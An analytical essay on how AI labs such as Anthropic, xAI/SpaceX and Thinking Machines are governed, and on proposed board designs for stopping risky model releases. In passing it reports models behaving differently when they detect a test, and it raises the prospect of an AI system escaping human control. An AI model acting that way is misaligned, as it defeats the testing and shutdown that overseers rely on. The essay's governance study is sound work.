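The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, which the registration statement calls the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of members decides how the LLC votes, so four of the seven can currently direct 50.1% of the vote.

According to Popular AI, if no majority of the founders agrees, the LLC generally has to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. Suppose three founders back one candidate, three back another and the seventh abstains. If Class A holders favour the second by 60% to 40%, the LLC's votes also split 60 to 40, and the second candidate wins. Ordinary shareholders would thus decide the outcome if the founders were seriously split.

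A founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep a say in the LLC. The remaining 2% of a 240-million-share stake would be worth about $400 million at the offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which this rule allows them to do without losing control. A founder's influence may therefore eventually have little to do with how much of the company they own.

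The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can use it, so if three remain, two people could decide who fills three seats on Anthropic's board.

After the share disappears, Class A holders will choose who fills those three seats. The board will also become staggered, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. A board of seven would have two groups of two and one of three.

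It is unclear how the trust's four seats would fit into these groups. If each of the other three seats fell into a different group, an investor who bought every Class A share would need three annual meetings to fill them all. Even then, the trust's directors would outnumber the investor's four to three. Delaware law also usually prevents shareholders from removing directors without cause when the board is staggered.

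Companies once commonly used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. But most large American companies now elect all their directors every year, because staggered terms also protect directors who do a bad job. Anthropic's shareholders will gain real influence over three seats only when the founders' share ends, and the new staggered terms will then make them wait to use it.

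### The controlled company exemption and the board's committees

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person or group has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic is in this category because of the trust's power over the board, so the company can opt out of some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors, who are non-executives without compromising ties.

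Strangely, the power of an independent trust exempts the company from a rule that would have kept executives off its nominating and governance committee. The company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee.

Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. The safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, so neither can outvote the other. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has experience at Novartis of deciding whether products are safe enough to sell, subject to review by regulators. Liddell helped take General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

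Sharma (2026), who advises on AI standards, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the committee "helps oversee" the safety and security of Anthropic's models. This sounds much weaker than the role of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Narasimhan and Liddell can question executives and take a problem to the full board, but they probably need two more directors' votes to stop a model.

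### Who decides on a release

The prospectus does not seem to reserve release decisions for the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" to that effect. Anthropic makes these decisions case by case. Before each release, a staff team called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

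Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific about who decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. Amodei's role is therefore as central as Sam Altman's under OpenAI's equivalent policy.

The trust has no general right to approve models, but it can veto one argument for releasing them. If Anthropic wants to release a model mainly because other developers' AI already creates similar risks, so that its own would add relatively little, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. That argument is tempting for any lab in a race, and Google DeepMind's framework lets internal reviewers accept a version of it.

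However, the veto comes from a company policy, which is normally easier to change than a charter. Sharma also asks who makes sure the company gets these approvals before it goes ahead. If executives described a release as safe on other grounds, the trustees might not learn until later that the comparison with competitors had mattered.

The board still has its general authority under Delaware law, so four directors could vote to delay a model's release even if the executives had approved it, provided they knew about the plan in time.

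### The case for insulation

Investors might punish Anthropic for a delay that later turned out to be wise. If the board held back a profitable model for six months, the cost would appear in the next financial results, while nobody could observe the accident the delay might have prevented. Shareholders at an ordinary company could replace the directors before anyone knew whether they had been right. Delaware's courts give directors of a public benefit corporation considerable protection against lawsuits over such a decision, and Anthropic's share classes also protect its directors' jobs.

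Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, notes that directors elected by the trust could withstand a falling share price fairly comfortably (Gadinis, 2026). He cites the prospectus letter in which the founders describe how Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026, before the founders had any special votes. The episode is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but weaker evidence that they need 50.1% of the vote to do so. However, Anthropic had no public shareholders at the time.

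The listing also gave Anthropic more money to cover a delayed launch. Sharma suggests a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, since a right to pause is of little use if exercising it would cause a financial crisis. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September. If those payments were spread evenly, about $17 billion would come due during a 90-day pause, which Anthropic could afford.

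Anthropic's total commitments are around $900 billion, though, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over a much longer period. It can pay for these only if it keeps growing very quickly. The share classes protect directors from impatient shareholders, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount if it released its models more slowly.

Unequal votes do not seem to have put many buyers off. Anthropic sold more shares than it had first planned, at a price above its announced range. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed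 by 2.4 points. The difference may partly arise because investors are more likely to accept unequal votes when a company looks very promising. The data also cover only shareholders' returns, so they cannot show whether founder control makes a company safer.

### Objections about money and accountability

Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If news of a delay cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose more than $2 billion on paper and the staff about $23 billion. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth should weaken their incentive to avoid delays, but a founder might also care a great deal about how much they can give.

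Dario Amodei addressed the concern on the day of the listing, promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. He may well mean it, but shareholders could do very little if he or a successor were no longer committed to that promise.

Outside shareholders can sue to make the trustees follow the trust's own rules only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the case. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would presumably not count towards that stake. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's stock carries ordinary votes, a 10% stake would cost around $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Suing the directors over their balancing duty is a separate claim with a far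 lower threshold of $2 million.

Gadinis thinks Anthropic's greatest weakness is monitoring. Insiders usually learn of a failure first and have reasons to hide it, as they did at Enron and FTX. Anthropic has admitted that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that it does not monitor all of their use. It also warned that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Even trustees and directors who are protected from investors depend on what the company tells them. Protection from shareholders could weaken monitoring further by removing one group of outsiders with a strong financial reason to ask awkward questions.

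Popular AI objects more broadly that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years. Paying customers and public investors have almost no formal say in those decisions, and other people affected by the technology have none. Giving public shareholders more votes would only partly address this, since they might use those votes to demand faster releases. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders could be described in much the same way.

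At least one investor group opposed the timing of the sale. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the listing, and on 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Its September call for a delay was about safety, according to the Investing.com story *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*, so it is not evidence of a protest against the founders' voting rights.

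### If the founders and trustees disagree

Suppose the trustees believe a new model needs three more months of testing and the founders want to release it now. The trustees cannot order a delay unless the release depends on the comparison with competitors that they have to approve. Otherwise, they would need to persuade four directors. If the three directors elected by the founders' vote refused, those four would have to include the holder of the designated seat.

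Neither the founders nor the trust could simply replace the other's directors. The founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's seats, and the trust has no vote on the other three. Adding seats would not obviously help the founders, because the registration statement provides for the trust's directors to form a majority of the authorised board.

The four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board. By contrast, OpenAI's directors were able to remove Altman from both positions in 2023. As a director, Amodei could still argue his case to those who had voted to dismiss him, and his sister would chair the board unless the directors replaced her. He could also appeal to the staff.

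The founders' most extreme option would be to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Earlier accounts put the threshold at 85%. If the founders' own shares count towards the majority, the seven could dissolve the trust without outside support, though any one of them could block it.

So far, the holders of these powers have rarely used them. The trust has elected directors, and Anthropic's management has delayed and restricted a model. No public evidence shows that the trust has removed a director, that the board has overruled Amodei on a release, or that employees have voted on a disputed seat. By early December the founders had held their special share for only about two weeks and had not yet needed it to win a contested election.

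## Labs where founders kept control

Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share that lets them choose three board members, but a trust chooses the other four. Elon Musk did not divide control this way when he founded xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's company register, dates xAI's formation to 9 March 2023. Musk was the only director, and Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, was the secretary.

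According to Fan and Nguyen, Musk believed that the big technology companies put profit ahead of safety, and he wanted to offer an alternative. But xAI's stated mission was to "advance our collective understanding of the universe", which doesn't mention safety and could be used to justify building almost any powerful model. Dan Hendrycks, one of the safety specialists whom OpenAI's old board had considered as a director, advised the xAI team. As an adviser, he could warn Musk about a model but had no vote.

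### xAI's lost benefit status

Musk first set up xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's rough equivalent of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and xAI to publish a report on its public impact. By default, Delaware requires companies to report only every two years and lets them keep the report from the public.

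CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024. Musk sued OpenAI that same year for abandoning its mission. The change at xAI attracted so little notice that Fan and Nguyen still called the company a benefit corporation in spring 2025. They also wrote that Musk was its only director. If that was true when xAI gave up the status, there was no other director who could have objected.

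The annual report would have given outsiders some evidence about xAI's conduct but no power to change it. Musk already controlled xAI, so losing the status mattered less for control than for what the public could learn about the company.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control". Musk, in other words, controlled the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX then sold shares to the public at $135 each, and expected trading to begin on 12 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). In October Musk said he would rename the AI business SpaceXSI because President Trump preferred the term "Super Intelligence",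 as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported.

The merger gave xAI a richer parent company. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and spent another $12.7 billion on data centres and other long-term assets. The division that consists mostly of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Musk once wanted Tesla to pay for OpenAI's research in much the same way.

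SpaceX has two classes of voting stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. The table shows the directors SpaceX expected to have at its listing, according to *S-1/A#2*, the preliminary prospectus it filed in June.

| Director | Elected by | Position and relevant ties |
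|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | Chief executive and chairman of SpaceX; chief executive of Tesla |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | President of SpaceX |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | Head of Valor, an investment firm that leases computers to xAI; former Tesla director |
| Donald Harrison | Class B | Google executive; has since resigned |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | Venture capitalist; sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it |
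| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shares | Venture capitalist; Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shares | Venture capitalist; attended SpaceX's board as an observer from 2009 |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shares | Venture capitalist; former Tesla director |

None of the eight directors comes from AI safety. SpaceX planned an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations, but no safety committee. The board can create one later.

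The board counts five of these directors (Ehrenpreis, Glein, Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek) as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but they still depend on Musk's votes. SpaceX (2026) announced that its underwriters had bought their full allowance of extra shares, which leaves Musk with roughly 82.3% of all votes. He also holds about 92% of the Class B stock, so he can choose the five directors whom Class B elects as well as the three whom all shareholders elect.

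### Who could stop a Grok release

If five of the other directors decided that a new version of Grok was too dangerous to release, they could outvote Musk and his two allies five to three. But Musk could then remove the four other Class B directors by signing a written consent, with no meeting, notice or reason. He could remove the other three the same way, using his votes in the general class. His new directors could reverse the decision, so the original five could delay the release only until Musk replaced them.

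SpaceX's seven other directors could not dismiss Elon Musk, even by a unanimous vote, the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters that this provision "is not common". A controlling shareholder can normally replace the board, but the board decides whether to keep the chief executive.

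Musk could keep this protection with less than 4% of SpaceX's stock, compared with the roughly 46% he held at the listing. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he needs slightly more than that to retain a majority of the class. Class B shares usually lose their extra votes when someone sells them, but not when Musk passes them to his family. The investors' association CII (2026) objected that Class B holders would keep the right to elect most of the board as long as a single share of the class existed.

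Shareholders would find it very hard to go to court. Anyone who sues on SpaceX's behalf must own, alone or with others, 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A balancing claim at a listed Delaware public benefit corporation requires $2 million in shares. A SpaceX shareholder who met the 3% threshold would also have to prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. An honest but reckless decision to release a model would probably not qualify. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warned that further challenges were possible.

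Nobody inside SpaceX can overrule Musk if he decides to release an AI model. Staff could refuse to help and governments could restrict the model, but neither has a seat on the board.

### Musk's other interests

Musk's control also matters because he has interests on both sides of some of SpaceX's deals. He runs Tesla and owned about 20% of it in late 2025. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. Three equipment leases commit xAI to paying about $20.2 billion to Valor, the firm Gracias founded and runs. Gracias also sits on the SpaceX committee that handles executive pay and recommends new directors.

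These deals may have been good for xAI, which needed many computers quickly. Under a new policy, SpaceX's audit committee must review most such deals, and a member with an interest in one cannot vote on it. But the committee's first two members were Glein and Jurvetson, whom Musk can remove.

A merger with Tesla would be a much larger test. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both boards had formed special committees to consider one. Musk now owns about 22% of Tesla and needs other shareholders' support to win votes there. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain related entities. If Tesla's other investors exchanged their stock for SpaceX shares, they would presumably get one vote per share or none, and Musk would gain the control over Tesla that he already has over SpaceX.

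### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly negotiated control of the board at her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, by Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, described terms that would give her one more vote than all the other directors combined.

Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined, so however many people join the board, she cannot lose a vote and the board cannot tie. With four other directors, who have one vote each, she has five votes and wins by five to four even if they all oppose her. If investors add two more directors, the others have six votes and she has seven.

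If the company is incorporated in Delaware, Murati might not need the other directors to attend board meetings. Where a Delaware charter gives directors unequal votes, the quorum normally depends on votes rather than the number of directors. Murati would hold a majority of the votes, so she could hold a valid meeting alone after giving proper notice. George Farley, the last director of Applied Energetics, lost in court because he lacked that power.

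The founding team would also have shares with 100 times the normal votes, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025). If everyone else's shares carried one vote, the team would need only about 1% of the stock to outvote all other shareholders. This would help Murati keep her board seat, and with it her weighted vote, as long as she held enough of those shares or her colleagues backed her.

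These were the reported terms of a deal still under negotiation. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) later reported that the company had raised close to $2 billion, but Thinking Machines declined to comment. It is unclear whether the final agreement kept the weighted vote, or whether that vote would count in a decision to dismiss Murati. SpaceX had to describe its voting rules and its directors' business ties when it sold shares to the public. A private lab does not have to disclose this information, and its shareholders can keep the contracts among themselves secret.

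Ilya Sutskever co-founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. The founders announced that it would make just one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. A lab that launches nothing in the meantime avoids many of the arguments over releases that divided OpenAI. But the announcement did not establish who could stop Sutskever from changing the business model. He became chief executive in 2025, which does not prove that he controls the board, since Altman was OpenAI's chief executive when Sutskever helped to dismiss him.

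### Is one decision-maker safer?

The best argument for founder control is that a committed founder can refuse investors' demands. If Murati wanted to spend another year testing a model and every investor on her board wanted to sell it, she would win the vote. She could also fill an empty seat without the stalemate that left OpenAI's board at six members in 2023. This control might appeal to her after her two days as OpenAI's interim chief executive.

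*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that Musk's freedom from constraint should worry even people who admire his talents so much that they see it as an advantage. An investor can believe that Musk will make SpaceX more valuable than anyone else could and still doubt that he will share that value fairly when he is on both sides of a merger.

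Before the listing, public pension officials objected more generally that voting power should match the money people have at risk (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, *Letter to SpaceX re*). That rule would protect investors but would not necessarily make AI safer.

The most important safety objection to founder control is that it makes the mission depend on one person's judgement. The venture investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that a founder who can win every board vote "invalidates the core function of the board". The other directors can still advise, but they cannot enforce the mission against the founder. This is worrying even if the founder is sincere, because people change their minds, misjudge risks and eventually leave their shares to somebody else.

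xAI shows how quickly priorities can shift. Musk founded it partly out of concern about safety, and it gave up its legal commitment to the public within about 14 months. In its prospectus, SpaceX promoted Grok's development as "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry". Companies write such documents to attract buyers, so this is not a full account of how Musk weighs speed against caution. But anyone who joined xAI because of its original aims had no vote with which to defend them.

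Founder control also gives founders more power than the argument for it requires. A founder needs only a veto over releases to resist impatient investors, but Murati's reported vote and Musk's shares let them push through a release that every other director opposes.

None of these companies has had a public boardroom fight like OpenAI's, but this is poor evidence that their directors agree or that their models are safe. OpenAI's divisions became public in 2023 because four directors had enough votes to act on them. Directors who know they will lose have little reason to force a vote, and may prefer to persuade the founder privately or leave. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026) reported that Harrison left SpaceX's board without any disagreement with the company. That may be true, and his job at Google, which competes with xAI, would have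 been reason enough to leave, but he could not have outvoted Musk if he had objected to something.

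## Proposed designs for boards that disagree

Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several designs that would give more power to directors who disagree with a founder or chief executive, or give the final decision to someone outside the board. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any design can withstand the profit motive for long.

### Tallarita's argument about profit

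Tallarita wrote in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023, two weeks after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. According to Board Agenda (2023), he accepted that a company with a serious social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives. OpenAI had formally done this, but Microsoft could still offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes this as essentially buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

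Even if lawyers closed that gap, Tallarita expects the company would struggle to raise money. Two equally capable labs might each need $10 billion, one with a watertight rule against profiting from risky models and the other with only a vague promise to act responsibly. Investors who care mainly about returns will pay more for shares in the lab with the vague promise, so it can buy more computing power and will probably build the better model. The stricter lab must then fall behind or loosen its rule. Tallarita calls this loss of purpose "amoral drift", a term he takes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales.

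Tallarita also argues that no contract can cover every future event, so company law gives someone, usually the board, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. But the directors' right to switch off an AI system might be worthless if the system had escaped human control. He therefore wants governments to control the most dangerous AI much as they control nuclear and biological hazards. He thinks good corporate governance can help in the meantime.

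Events since 2023 partly support Tallarita. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. But Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares to the public in November 2026 despite its trust. He could reply that investors paid so much because they expect the trust not to interfere, and nobody can disprove this until the trust blocks something lucrative.

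Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back powerful models for safety reasons, but they did so when investors were eager to fund them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether American labs would rethink their guardrails if they had to compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything.

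Gatti agrees with much of Tallarita's argument and concludes that companies need to write more specific rules until somebody invents an incentive for boards to prevent disasters. Boards serve investors fairly well without much supervision because executive pay and market pressure reward them for it, but nothing comparable rewards them for preventing a disaster. Gatti mentions letting the groups a company affects appoint directors, perhaps with a veto over sensitive matters, and giving those groups a right to sue. One difficulty is that management or investors usually pay the lawyers who draft the rules. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was unusual because two attorneys general negotiated on the public's behalf.

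Tallarita advises looking for directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. He suspected that the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts. He had the same worry about the more conventional business people who replaced them. The advice is sensible but would be hard to write into a charter.

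### When a mission's guardians do too much

Other critics worry about directors who take the mission seriously and make things worse. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, examine "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have had both investors and guardians whose mission clearly conflicted with profit from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

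When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the company a board controlled by independent directors who would pick their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about twenty years the two sides settled their differences privately.

In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities. During the long dispute that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had therefore both harmed investors and brought about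 the result they were trying to prevent, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The attempt to dismiss Altman nearly destroyed the company, and most of the directors who voted for it lost their seats. But two cases can't show how often guardians fail, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The comparison is also imperfect, because an ordinary board might have dismissed a chief executive it could not trust. Still, both boards seem to have underestimated how easily the other side could get around a clear formal power.

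Fried and Reiter think investors are safer with a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of them dismiss the guardians. Anthropic had one when they wrote, but since the listing, dissolving the trust has reportedly required the founders' agreement as well. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also argue that guardians at one or two labs won't help society much, because competitors without guardians will rush to take up whatever those labs turn down.

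### Separate boards for the nonprofit and the company

One possible reform for a lab controlled by a nonprofit is to bar anyone from serving on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The nonprofit's directors would choose their own successors and appoint the company's directors. The company's board would run the business, but the nonprofit could replace the company's directors and veto specified major changes. A state attorney general could step in if the nonprofit neglected its purpose.

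This design can fail if the nonprofit's directors know too little about the company to use their powers, have no staff of their own, or act too slowly to replace a company director before a launch.

The best evidence on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where they are common. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied 113 of them using data from 2003 to 2008. Earlier studies had found that such companies were about as profitable as those with ordinary investors. This was surprising because nobody at a foundation gets richer when the company does well.

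To find out why, Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with one another. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how far a foundation's structure separates its board from the company's managers. Companies with more distance performed better financially, and the relationship was strong and statistically significant. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors who are separate from the managers behave more like owners and judge the company by its results.

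This finding reflects poorly on OpenAI, where nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But it is a correlation, and foundations may find it easier to keep their distance from companies that are already doing well.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. A lab with little debt could more easily afford to delay releasing a model. But a foundation that rarely replaces managers may keep a chief executive it ought to dismiss.

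An American case is less encouraging. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey planned to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trust gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that the trust's announcement raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% and its retreat lowered the price by nearly 12%, relative to what they would have expected without the news. Investors evidently thought the company would be worth more without the trust. The case also suggests that local or electoral concerns may influence how an elected official supervises a charity.

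None of this research tested whether a board can judge a dangerous product. A company can survive for decades and make good profits while creating a small risk of an enormous disaster. Six years of accounts would probably not reveal that risk, and they leave out most harm to third parties. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, makes products that could hurt people, but regulators must approve each drug before it goes on sale, whereas an AI lab's board may be the last check before a release.

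The missions also differ. The Hershey trust exists to fund a school, so it wants the company to make money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first purpose is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business and research. Fried and Reiter point out that both aims fit well with what other shareholders want, while the OpenAI Foundation might have to make its company poorer to fulfil its mission. They also mention Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, whose controlling organisations have no outside investors to consider.

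### A safety committee with a veto

A committee of directors that holds a veto can stop a release without winning a vote of the full board. The full board, or a nonprofit above it, usually picks the members. The company's charter or a contract sets out what the committee can block, and executives who ignored it would break the company's rules. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main working example.

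The scope of such a veto is hard to define. Fried and Reiter think that many AI projects raise safety and security issues, so the committee could end up with a say over much of the business. If its powers are narrow, executives can describe a risky decision as one the committee does not cover. Whoever picks the members can also choose people who are unlikely to object.

The veto may not last. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

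Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would not have a veto. Fan and Nguyen think the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have many shortcomings, and they take the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that its structure was ineffective.

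The committee would follow AI's risks and benefits with help from inside and outside specialists. It would recommend compliance rules to the full board, require periodic audits and create a system for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could publish a list of researchers willing to serve.

The proposal models the safety committee on listed companies' audit, pay and nomination committees. It acknowledges that start-ups would feel the cost, but treats AI safety as important enough to justify it. It also partly answers the worry about competitors without such safeguards, because it would apply to every start-up in a state. It would change some of today's boards considerably. SpaceX planned no safety committee when it listed its shares, and neither member of Anthropic's safety committee is an AI researcher.

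Tallarita's argument is a serious problem for this proposal, because the committee could only make recommendations to a board that might care more about profit. Whoever controlled the board would presumably also choose the committee's members. Elon Musk, for example, could appoint three experts he liked and remove any who became troublesome. A venture capital association also seems a poor source of members willing to go against venture capitalists' interests.

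Companies could avoid the rule by incorporating in another state. Musk set up xAI in Nevada, and SpaceX is a Texas company. A law about start-ups might not cover Google DeepMind. The legal precedent is also weaker than Fan and Nguyen suggest. The passages they quote from the federal regulation mostly require listed companies to disclose which committees they have and whether the members are independent. Stock exchanges impose many of the actual requirements, and Nasdaq exempts controlled companies such as Anthropic from some of them.

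It may also be difficult to find enough experts without ties to a competitor, as it was for DeepMind's ethics board.

A state could strengthen the proposal by letting the committee halt a release and preventing the company from removing committee members during a dispute. The committee would then be much like OpenAI's, but a statute would back its powers. It would also need a way to correct its own mistakes, or it could repeat what happened at Ben & Jerry's.

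### Directors chosen by employees or the public

Employees usually learn that a model is dangerous before the directors do, which is a good reason to let them elect someone to the board. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, German law gives workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses top managers. If a vote ties twice, the chair gets an extra vote. The shareholders' representatives can normally ensure that the chair comes from their side, so workers have a lot of influence but rarely the final say.

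A lab could write a similar rule into its charter. The employees' director would have the same vote and duties as any other, and in Delaware could go to court to see the company's records. The main weakness is that employees at AI labs often own valuable shares. Fried and Reiter list employees paid in equity, along with investors, founders and business partners, among the groups that guardians may fail to resist. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive. If only the safety staff could vote, they might choose someone more cautious, but executives decide who works on safety and could influence the result through hiring.

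Governments have occasionally appointed company directors too. When Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president name three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. Directors like these could speak for people who will never own shares in an AI lab. But three directors out of fifteen can't stop a release, and a government may want faster AI for military or economic reasons. The veto Gatti suggests would make a public appointee much more powerful, and would also give whoever won the last election a large say over which models a private company could release.

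### An outside ethics board

Outsiders can also advise or restrain a lab without becoming directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether its decisions are binding on the company) and resources.

The board could advise directors on research, fundraising or commercial partnerships. It could also commission outside tests, hear from whistleblowers or write the rules for releasing models. For example, it might recommend a staged release, in which the company releases a smaller version first and a larger one only if nobody seriously misuses the smaller one. Schuett and colleagues think overseeing releases is especially worthwhile because a release is one of the last good opportunities to prevent harm.

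A company would usually pick at least the first members of its ethics board. If the board is a separate legal entity, a contract can set out its powers. A board with a contractual right to approve releases could in principle sue a company that ignored it, whereas an advisory board would have nothing to enforce. Meta's Oversight Board already makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but a single post matters far less to Meta's income than a new model does to an AI lab's.

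Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had a policing ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced, without consulting the board, plans to put drones with Tasers in schools, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Their resignations were a public protest, but they also effectively ended the board's oversight.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's teams may check a model less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes. But a part-time board may only have time for a quick check.

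### How directors find out about a problem

A director with a veto won't know to use it if nobody reports a failed test. The public usually knows even less than the directors. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

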